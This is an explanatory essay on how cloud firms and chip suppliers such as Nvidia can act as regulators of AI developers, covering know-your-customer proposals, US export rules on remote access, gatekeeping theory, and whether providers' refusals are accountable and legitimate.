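# Accountability when cloud firms and chipmakers act as regulators of AI developers

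## How cloud firms and chipmakers can regulate AI developers

AI developers need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most rent it from cloud firms, which buy specialised chips from a few manufacturers, mainly Nvidia. Governments can therefore control AI developers indirectly, without inspecting each one. They can require suppliers to identify their customers, report certain uses, or turn some customers away. Suppliers can also set such conditions even when no law requires it. Here, a compute provider is any firm that rents out AI computing power or sells the chips that supply it.

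Suppose a start-up wants to train a model and asks to rent 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a cloud firm for a year. The firm replies that it cannot support the request and gives no reason. Another customer may have bought the capacity, or the firm may doubt that the start-up can pay. A screening tool may have linked one of the start-up's investors to a country under US export controls. The firm may dislike the sort of model the start-up wants to build, or its own chip supplier may have forbidden it to serve such customers. Without knowing the reason, the start-up cannot tell whether to wait, find a guarantor, correct a mistake or try another provider.

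### From chipmaker to developer

Chips change hands several times before a developer can use them. Nvidia designs them, and other companies fabricate and package them. The first buyer may not be the firm that will run them. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project of the research group Epoch AI, chip vendors sometimes deliver to server assemblers, which build the machines and pass them on. Distributors and other sellers handle part of the trade. A cloud firm then installs the servers in a data centre, provides power and cooling, and rents out access over the internet. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes regulating AI through cloud firms, therefore places these firms in the middle of the supply chain.

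The largest general cloud firms, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips, most of which they buy from Nvidia. Compute can pass through further companies before it reaches a developer. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes San Francisco Compute, a company that vets data centres and rents out their capacity to customers ranging from Nvidia to small start-ups.

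Someone can refuse at each of these handovers. A government can withhold an export licence. The manufacturer can decline to allocate chips to a particular cloud firm. A seller can restrict which customers the cloud firm serves. Stan (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that in November 2026 sellers told neoclouds they would get no Nvidia chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. The cloud firm or a reseller can also turn the developer down. The developer usually deals only with the last firm in the chain, so if the obstacle is two or three steps further up, the person who writes the refusal may not know the reason for it.

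### Who owns compute and who rents it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that is not for rent, since Meta has no cloud division and the others use part of their chips themselves. Nvidia's sales are also concentrated, with four or five customers accounting for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI collected.

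Even the best-known AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of their compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic. Renting does not by itself put a developer in a weak position. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and, more recently, SpaceX. A cloud firm that turned Anthropic away would lose one of the largest buyers in the world, and Anthropic would still have other suppliers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use chips that their parent companies own, so a rule that covered only rented chips would largely miss them. Heim and colleagues recommend covering in-house use as well.

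The start-up with its order for 4,000 chips has no such leverage. *硅谷AI现状*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), quotes SemiAnalysis figures showing that an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. At the March price, the order comes to about $82 million a year. The article also reports that some cloud firms now want multi-year contracts, up to 30% of the contract value in advance, and in some cases a guarantor. Thirty per cent of a single year's rent would be about $25 million. A developer that has struggled to find one cloud firm willing to take it on these terms cannot easily ignore a refusal.

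The evidence is mixed on how hard it is for AI developers to find another compute supplier. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes start-ups that lease and resell compute and now have trouble finding enough. But The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, citing brokers, that other start-ups seem to have rented too much. Epoch AI also notes that the top labs leave much of the world's AI compute unused, so a start-up that one cloud firm turns away may well find another.

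Developers can't switch cloud providers to avoid a condition set further up the supply chain, such as terms that Nvidia's sellers could impose on every neocloud. Google and Amazon would be partial exceptions because they have their own AI chips.

Careful design could spare small developers much of this. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply only to customers who use compute on the scale of the most advanced models, which would exempt most start-ups. How much a rule affects smaller developers therefore depends a good deal on where it sets the threshold, and on whether providers also apply the duties to customers below it as a precaution.

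### Regulator, intermediary and target

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott et al., 2017), a political science paper, presents a general model of regulation with three parties, where most accounts have two. The regulator makes the rule, the target is the party whose conduct the regulator wants to change, and the intermediary carries out part of the work of regulating, for instance by monitoring the target. Airlines are intermediaries when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding. For compute, a government is the regulator, the cloud firm or chip seller is the intermediary, and the AI developer is the target.

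Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal write in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* that intermediaries draw on their own capabilities, authority and legitimacy. A cloud firm clearly has capabilities, since it holds the billing records and can switch off the machines. Its authority over a developer comes from a contract and from owning the hardware. Critics dispute whether it has any legitimacy as a regulator.

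The model also allows for chains of regulatory actors. *Enriching the RIT framework*, also by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses that it matters how intermediaries are selected and who selects them. Such chains exist in compute. When a chip seller forbids a neocloud to serve certain customers, the neocloud is both the seller's target and the intermediary that applies the seller's condition to developers. It took on the intermediary role by buying chips, without any government selecting it.

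Regulation under the model need not involve a government. According to AAPSS (2017), the journal issue in which the model appeared applies it to all forms of regulation, not only those of the state. A cloud firm that enforces a policy it wrote is both regulator and intermediary.

### Where a provider's decision comes from

A supplier may refuse an order because the law requires it to. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, took effect on November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports advanced chips or passes them on needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered,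 in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip capability that can be added up across chips. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipment. BIS had taken the view since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Southeast Asia that turned away a large Chinese customer in October 2026 was therefore probably following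 its own policy or somebody's request. A month later it could cite a rule, though the refusal might have looked the same to the customer.

A provider may also act under informal government pressure. An official might say by phone or in a meeting that the government would prefer the provider not to serve a certain customer, which leaves no written record for that customer to read. No statute requires the provider to comply, but it may depend on the same government for licences and contracts.

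The remaining source is the provider's own commercial or ethical policy. A cloud firm may refuse customers who are poor credit risks, who might embarrass it, or whose projects it thinks dangerous. Heim and colleagues expect providers to enforce their own terms of service as well as outside rules.

In practice, the sources of a restriction are hard to separate. A firm that fears a penalty for serving the wrong customer may also refuse lawful ones, which is known as over-compliance. The sellers' ban on any Chinese customers goes further than the BIS threshold, and it is hard to say how much of it the law requires and how much is caution. Nvidia's sales staff communicated its own earlier limit on cloud customers' Chinese business by word of mouth, with no official document, as ServerNews reports in *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), citing the Financial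 Times. A neocloud that hears a condition from a salesperson cannot tell whether a lawyer drafted it, an official asked for it, or a manager thought of it.

### What providers do: identify, record, report, refuse

Regulation through suppliers can range from a passport check to a shutdown, and a government can require one task without the others. Heim and colleagues divide these tasks slightly differently, into the capacities to secure, keep records, verify and enforce, and treat reporting separately.

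Identifying means establishing who a customer is and who owns it. Banks have long had such know-your-customer (KYC) duties. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed extending them to US cloud firms, which would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 makes KYC checks a licence condition for certain chips exported to China. The recipient must run the checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

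Recording means keeping information about what customers use. Cloud firms already do much of this for billing. Heim and colleagues think billing information and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the job has used. The provider could not see what data the customer trained on, or which safety tests it ran, without access to the customer's code and data.

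Reporting means passing information to the authorities. A provider can keep records and disclose them only under a warrant, or the law can require it to notify the government of every very large training run. The difference matters to the customer, who may never learn that a report exists.

A cloud firm or chipmaker can refuse service by turning away a new customer, limiting what an existing customer may do, or cutting that customer off. Refusals raise the most serious questions of accountability because a mistaken refusal can make the customer lose its project, while an error in an identity check usually leads to a few days' delay and some paperwork.

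### What it means for a provider to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. This is narrower than the everyday use of "accountable" as praise for organisations that behave openly and fairly. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and reach a judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine to bad publicity. All of these elements must be present. In Bovens's view, publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting people beforehand doesn't count either, because accountability comes after the fact.

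Bovens had European public institutions in mind, but his definition applies well enough to cloud firms because it concerns what an actor owes to whom and does not depend on the actor's good character. *Two Concepts of Accountability* makes this contrast explicit by distinguishing accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A cloud firm might treat every applicant fairly and still be accountable to none of them. It might also be accountable to BIS for serving a customer it should have refused, but to nobody for refusing a customer it should have served.

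Applied to the start-up and its unexplained email, this yields five questions to put to any scheme that works through compute providers.

- Who authorised the rule? Bovens's definition takes the actor's authority for granted. With a private firm one has to ask whether it has a mandate, meaning authority to make or apply the rule that someone can trace back to a legislature.
- Can the customer read the rule? A forum cannot judge a refusal without a standard to hold it against, and a customer cannot comply with a condition it has never seen.
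- Must the provider give reasons? This is the duty to explain, and it has to be a duty. An explanation that the provider may withhold whenever it likes does not count.
- Can the customer appeal? There has to be some forum, inside the firm or outside it, that can overturn the decision or attach a cost to it.
- Is the decider disinterested? This too goes beyond Bovens. A provider could publish its rules, give reasons and hear appeals, and still gain from the refusal.

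Supporters of regulation through compute providers argue that advanced AI needs large numbers of chips, and that a few suppliers can see and control who gets them. They say governments should therefore enforce their rules by legally requiring these suppliers to check customers and, where necessary, refuse them.

Some critics object that no legislature gave cloud firms and chipmakers the power to decide who may develop AI. They say that a firm refusing a customer does not have to give reasons or offer an appeal, although the refusal can be as severe in effect as a government ban.

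Other critics point to the providers' conflicts of interest. Several providers build AI models themselves or have partner labs, meaning developers they hold a stake in or are tied to by large supply contracts. Such a provider would be judging its own competitors, and could use safety or security as a pretext for self-preferencing, which means treating its own products and partner labs better than the rivals that depend on it.

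## The case for regulating AI developers through compute providers

Laws often make one private party responsible for stopping another's wrongdoing, as they do with banks and airlines. The legal scholar Kraakman (1986) asked in *Gatekeepers* when governments should do this. He was thinking mainly of professionals such as lawyers and accountants, who can stop a client's fraud by withholding their help and whom he called gatekeepers. Private gatekeeping, in this sense, means preventing misconduct by refusing the wrongdoer a product or service it needs.

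Kraakman thought the law should compel gatekeeping only under certain conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whichever other suppliers it could turn to.
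- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

He also counted the costs to innocent third parties, because a duty to police clients can sour relations with honest ones.

### Kraakman's conditions applied to compute

A developer planning a very large model has little to fear from a fine. California's SB 53, which regulates developers directly, covers training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and carries penalties of up to $1 million (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Renting the chips for a run of that size would cost about $163 million at March 2026 prices. A fine may also come too late. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues 2024) argues that once a model exists, anyone with a copy can run it on relatively little hardware. Criminal groups or hostile states, which legal penalties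 hardly affect, might steal a copy. It is safer to act before training finishes, while the developer still needs thousands of chips in one place.

The deterrence argument assumes that the developer has broken a rule, but training a large model is lawful in itself. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That leaves US providers to enforce export controls, sanctions and whatever duties individual states place on developers. The argument works well for export controls but badly where no law defines the misconduct, because the provider would have to define it.

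Providers have little commercial reason to turn a customer away. A cloud firm would earn its $163 million whether or not the developer had tested its model for dangerous capabilities. It checks large customers, but mostly to make sure they can pay. Judging by banking, even a legal duty changes little until someone enforces it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that from 1972 to 1985 American banks largely ignored their reporting duties, which regulators did not enforce. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports from banks then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive.

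Reliability is the hardest condition to meet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer refused by one cloud firm can split its order among others or take it to another country. Refusal works only if every supplier available to the developer applies the same rule. Egan and Heim think a purely American rule would still reach far, because US technology companies own most of the world's large data centres. But they warn that acting alone could push customers towards countries with laxer rules and eventually weaken the US position in the market.

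Advocates have a good argument on cost as long as the threshold stays high. Egan and Heim note that orders on this scale cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, so the provider already knows who is asking. Banks have to screen far more customers. By Egan and Heim's figures, US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting rules, had a 2024 budget of $229 million. Governments have reason to like the arrangement, since private firms do most of the work and pay for it.

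Honest customers would bear some of that burden. Heim and colleagues concede that new duties on providers and customers could make it harder for smaller firms to enter the market and give the hyperscalers more power. They hope public standards and open-source compliance tools would limit both effects.

### Chips compared with data, code and people

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled staff, and a government could regulate any of these. Sastry and colleagues prefer compute because of four properties. It is detectable, since large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can physically keep someone from using a chip, whereas a published algorithm is available to everybody. It is quantifiable, because one can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also highly concentrated.

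One paper rates compute "high" on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration. Data scores low on detectability and concentration, and algorithms score low on detectability and excludability. Talent is hard to quantify, and governments have good reasons not to restrict what people think or whom they work with. A trained model, the product of these inputs, scores low on detectability because it is so easy to copy.

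The ratings reflect the judgement of a large group of authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, rather than a formal measurement. They also admit that looking only at deep learning, the compute-hungry branch of AI behind today's best-known systems, biases their analysis towards finding compute important. Still, 8,000 chips are clearly harder to move across a border than a training algorithm, which a person can email in a second.

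Some stages of the supply chain are more concentrated than others. Sastry and colleagues name ASML as the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC fabricates the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Cloud computing also has a few very large firms, but neoclouds and resellers add many smaller ones. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run, although only a minority house AI chips. So the concentration argument supports control over chip sales more strongly than control over rentals.

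An exporter cannot take a chip back after selling it or control what the buyer does with it, but a cloud provider can limit or end a customer's access. Egan and Heim therefore advise against banning Chinese customers from the cloud altogether. They would rather let ordinary users in and monitor the few who want enormous amounts of compute. They think a ban would reduce American firms' market share and encourage China to build its own supply.

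### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues assign providers four roles. As securers, providers protect customers' models from theft. Most already have measures such as locks, guards and firewalls. These are probably enough against opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too, but almost certainly inadequate against state hackers. As record keepers, providers hold usage data that investigators could use after an accident to identify the developer responsible. As verifiers, they compare what a customer says it is doing with how it uses the hardware. As enforcers, they can slow a job down, refuse service or end service.

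How well a provider could verify anything depends on what it can observe. The table draws on Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several more.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Who is renting | Much of it, with false details |
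| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, network traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the job looks like training | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The same, more precisely | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data, settings | Normally no | What the model is and which tests it has had | Not applicable |

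The customer's bill and the technical readings support two kinds of estimate. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer could have performed by multiplying chip speed by hours of use and an assumed utilisation rate. Workload classification estimates what kind of job the chips were doing. In training, thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet, whereas a chatbot serving the public must communicate with its users constantly.

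Software can recognise such patterns quite well under favourable conditions. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. They doubt that the classifiers would do as well in commercial data centres, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few standard set-ups. Even a 5% error rate could do harm if every mistake led to a report to a regulator. If a provider screened 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were reportable, a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50 jobs, five for each reportable one.

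Contracts and privacy commitments prevent a provider from looking at its customer's files. Confidential computing may eventually help by using protected areas of a chip to let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest. However, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

These limits affect what kind of gatekeeper a provider can be. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who refuse people on simple criteria, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence what it does. Accountants can be chaperones because they read their clients' books. A cloud firm knows that a customer has rented 8,000 chips and is probably training a model, so it can report the customer or check its name against a list, but it can't judge from this whether the model will be safe.

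### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Several rules and proposals use 10²⁶ operations as their threshold, and it is easy to work out what that means for a cloud firm. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40% of that. One chip then performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the whole run takes

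10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

That is nearly 8,000 chips running continuously for a year, or about 32,000 for 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, although the same arithmetic gives only about 38,000 at that rate. On any of these numbers, the customer is easy to notice because it has to book far in advance, needs chips close together on a fast network, and faces a bill of more than $100 million.

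The start-up from the previous section, with its order for 4,000 chips, would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, half the threshold. Egan and Heim want providers to track each customer's total chip-hours and set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, so the start-up would reach the first warning. They also suggested in 2023 that the threshold should start at the compute used for models like GPT-4, which Rahman, citing Epoch AI, puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At that level, the start-up would need a full identity check after about five months. Egan and Heim note that developers can use two to four times as much compute in total as the final training run needs, so a provider that counts only chip-hours could not tell whether the start-up's largest model was much smaller than its total usage implied.

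A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is now very low for the largest developers. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimate in the previous section. If it could use them all for one training run at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in under two days. The threshold once applied only to frontier developers, but by now it would also apply to a second tier of companies with less money for compliance staff.

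A developer is much harder to notice if it splits its work among providers. If it spreads 69 million chip-hours over ten cloud firms, each sees an order for about 800 chips for a year, worth some $16 million, and none sees a total near the threshold. Some bank customers have long used the same tactic, called structuring, splitting their cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 a day above which American banks must report them.

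Heim and colleagues reply that splitting a training run across providers becomes impractical at large scales. They expect each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is set just above today's models, a developer building the next generation would need more than ten providers, each with a large cluster to spare. This argument is persuasive for a developer aiming at 10²⁷ operations, but a developer aiming slightly above 10²⁶ could stay under the threshold by using two providers.

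Providers could close much of this gap by comparing their customer lists. Egan and Heim recommend this, using cryptographic methods that would let firms identify shared customers without revealing the rest. They want the US antitrust authorities to issue guidance first, since competitors who share customer information may be breaking the law. Sharing would also make mistakes more harmful. A developer wrongly suspected by one firm now loses one supplier, but could lose several if other firms rely on the same information.

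### Know-your-customer proposals since 2023

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would first collect a company's registration papers, identify its directors, and record the name, birth date and nationality of anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would ask what the compute was for and watch for usage that did not fit the answer. It would report customers who matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Signs of high risk could include an unclear source of funding, board members with significant ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. The provider would also keep records of every customer it served or refused above the threshold, for use in investigations. Egan and Heim do not suggest giving those records to refused customers.

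Not all of the industry resisted. Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, called for KYC in its 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Egan and Heim take this as a sign of goodwill, though they advise the government to bring in outside experts so that the firms do not steer their own regulator. Microsoft also had less to lose from such a rule than its smaller competitors, because hyperscalers can absorb compliance costs more easily than neoclouds.

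The US government took up part of the idea in January 2024, when BIS proposed its rule for cloud firms. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, they would also have had to report any foreign customer whose transaction could result in a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The government would have decided when providers had to refuse service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Secretary of Commerce could have imposed "special measures", which might prohibit or set conditions on dealings with certain foreign customers or whole jurisdictions.

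Critics objected to how much the rule covered. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, warned cloud firms of an "expansive" definition that included services with little connection to AI training, such as content delivery networks and domain name resolution. In 2023, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advises the president, had already criticised identity checks on all foreign cloud customers. According to Heim and colleagues, critics of these checks said they would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and making American providers less competitive. Those criticisms have less force against the scheme Heim and colleagues want, which would cover only a few dozen very large customers. Their scheme would, however, include domestic developers,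 whom the BIS proposal left out.

The proposal has since stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted in a March 2025 copy of its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The proposal rested on two executive orders. Order 14110, the basis for the duty to report AI training, has been revoked, according to a March 2026 presidential notice on govinfo. The same notice continues the national emergency that the other order addresses, so identity checks may still have a legal basis. BIS has meanwhile turned to export licences. In January 2026 it made KYC checks a condition for certain chip exports to China, and its separate rule on remote access followed in November.

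California's legislature tried to cover domestic customers as well. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, ask about the customer's business purpose, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, which followed in 2025, places its duties on developers.

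### Ways around the provider

A developer can avoid a cloud firm's checks by owning its chips, as Google and Meta mostly do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as a main weakness of provider records, which cover neither privately owned hardware nor a customer's combined usage across several suppliers. Smaller developers have begun to buy chips too. The seller can check who they are at the time of sale but cannot see what they train two years later. For hardware that developers own, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Without such measures, KYC would burden developers that rent chips but not the richer ones that own them.

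As algorithms improve, developers can also match last year's models with less compute, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. Egan and Heim would have the government review the threshold regularly and lower it if necessary. But a lower threshold covers more customers, most of them harmless, and weakens the argument that the rule affects only a few large firms. Some dangerous systems may need too little compute to reach any sensible threshold. Sastry and colleagues give the example of narrow models in fields such as biology.

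*Beyond Training* (2026) reports Alexander's argument that capable, efficient models that anyone can download make control through compute partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through a small number of cloud firms. The paper adds that KYC is much harder for running models than for training them. A training customer makes one large, long commitment, while a model in use may receive a constant stream of small requests, many of them generated by other software.

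Heim and colleagues expect new and possibly dangerous abilities to appear first in the models that use the most compute, and later in models that use less. If they are right, controls on large training runs would give governments some warning and time to prepare before an ability spreads. That delay is useful, but it would not keep the ability out of the wrong hands permanently.

A developer might also spread its training over many small sites, each below the size that regulators monitor. Rahman modelled this and finds it feasible, but increasingly inefficient and expensive as the AI model grows. He also notes that the largest data centres are too conspicuous to hide. He recommends measures including registering smaller clusters, tracking chips, examining company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. Most of these are jobs for a government rather than a cloud firm.

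### A useful control point or the only practical one

People in this debate conflate the claim that compute providers are a useful place to apply rules to AI developers with the stronger claim that they are the only practical place, so that governments must either use them or leave developers alone. Someone who accepts the stronger claim will tolerate a good deal of unfairness from providers, because they believe the alternative is no control at all.

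The evidence for the weaker claim is good. Providers already hold the relevant records, very large customers stand out, and a cloud firm can stop a job faster than a court can. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes regulators in other industries using large firms to police their business partners. The firms write inspection rights into their contracts and pressure partners who break the rules. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for agencies short of money and staff, but warns that bad design would give firms broad, unaccountable authority.

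Advocates mostly do not make the stronger claim. Heim and colleagues present their scheme as a complement to regulating developers directly. Sastry and colleagues come closest, arguing that rules on the use of AI systems cannot prevent the worst harms unless governments also oversee development, and that compute is probably the most feasible input to track. Even if they are right, a public agency could do the tracking by keeping a register of advanced chips, finding the largest data centres from their power consumption, and sending its own inspectors.

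Because there are only a few very large customers, they are easy for providers to screen and also easy for a government to regulate directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out training runs at the frontier, and only once or twice a year. A regulator can write to each of them. Providers help most when a developer has not come forward or has given false information, because the regulator can check the providers' billing records. They are also useful when a government needs to stop a developer quickly. Providers can do both without deciding for themselves who deserves compute.

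*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes an arrangement that leaves little to the provider's judgement. Cloud firms would have to deny compute above a set threshold to anyone without verified status, and regulators would inspect their records and systems. The rule could still be too strict, or the list of verified customers wrong, but a customer who was refused would know which rule had been applied and which agency to complain to.

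The more a government relies on providers, the more closely it has to supervise them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that providers set their prices and choose their customers, and they call for spot checks and perhaps licences. They worry most about providers that own or partly fund a developer they supply. Both companies profit when the developer moves fast, so both have a reason to file false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest remedies including outside scrutiny and rules to keep the two sufficiently independent. They expect the scheme to have only a limited effect on competition because it would apply to so few firms, but they leave a full analysis to others.

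The paper also lists what a government would need before asking providers to enforce anything: formal rules on when a developer may have large amounts of compute, official channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority. It says enforcement should include a process for appeal and correction. Yet it encourages providers to write safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for the government, and it does not call for a right of appeal in those cases.

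## The objection that no legislature gave providers this power

When a cloud firm refuses a customer because an export rule forbids the sale, the customer can trace the decision back to an agency and from there to Congress. When the firm refuses because its managers think the customer's model would be dangerous, nobody outside the firm has authorised the decision. Critics think this makes such refusals illegitimate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

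1. Deciding who may build advanced AI is a public decision.
2. Public decisions need authority that someone can trace back to a legislature.
3. A provider using its own discretion has no such authority.
4. So its refusals lack legitimacy.

If the argument works, it shows that governments should not leave it to firms to decide whom to refuse. It does not show that a refusal is illegal, or even mistaken. A cloud firm would be right to turn away a group planning a biological attack, with or without a mandate.

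### Testing the premises

The obvious reply to the first premise is that any seller may choose its customers. In United States v. Colgate (1919), the US Supreme Court recognised a business's general right to choose whom it deals with, though later statutes and cases have added exceptions, such as bans on racial discrimination. On this view, a cloud firm that refuses the start-up's order for 4,000 chips is only deciding what happens to its own chips, and is no more making policy than a landlord who turns down a tenant.

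That reply is good when the provider is one firm among many, but it weakens as more providers refuse on the same grounds. If a chip seller imposes the same condition on every neocloud, the start-up faces something close to a licensing system, run by a company that nobody elected. The common law long required innkeepers and carriers to serve anyone who could pay, partly because a traveller turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. The comparison fits only some developers, since some can find another supplier more easily than others. A refusal over poor credit is a private decision even if it ruins the customer. The first premise is most plausible where a provider applies a general rule about who should have advanced AI and the developer has no comparable supplier to turn to.

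The objection is stronger where elected officials have already considered a rule and rejected it, as when Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. If the main cloud firms all wrote the bill's customer checks into their contracts, they would privately impose requirements that the governor had refused to sign into law. The firms could answer, correctly as a matter of law, that he rejected a duty and did not forbid anyone to run the checks voluntarily. But the developers who opposed the bill would face the restrictions even though they had won the political argument.

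The second premise is too strong as a general claim. Judges develop the common law, and engineers' associations write technical standards that whole industries follow, with little help from legislatures. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between the legitimacy a decision gets from citizens' participation and the legitimacy it gets from its results. A cloud firm could claim the second kind, because it knows the hardware and can act within hours, while Congress may take years. But someone has to be able to judge the results, and nobody can inspect the model that a refused developer never trained. A firm that refuses too many people therefore looks just as careful as one that refuses the right ones. Members of a standards body have also usually agreed to take part, whereas a start-up has agreed to nothing before its first contract. The premise is reasonable for decisions that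 protect the public by stopping someone from doing something lawful.

A public mandate charges somebody with deciding on the public's behalf, usually for a stated purpose and within limits, whereas permission to refuse a customer leaves a provider free to act for its own reasons. This distinction answers a possible objection to the third premise, that a provider's right to refuse comes from the law of property and contract, which legislatures and courts made. If that origin were enough for a public mandate, everything the law permits would have one.

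A more effective reply is that providers often do not use their own discretion. If a statute or a valid regulation requires the refusal, the third premise is false and the argument fails. Many real refusals are partly required by law. A seller that refuses every Chinese customer, including those below the threshold in the November 2026 BIS rule, is required to make only some of those refusals.

### Whether Congress has authorised control of remote access

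Export controls are the best candidate for a public mandate in this field, but their reach is uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but renting a chip over the internet moves no hardware. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a press release from Senator Dave McCormick's office, states that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. The bill it announces would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology through cloud services. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists two Republican sponsors, McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons.

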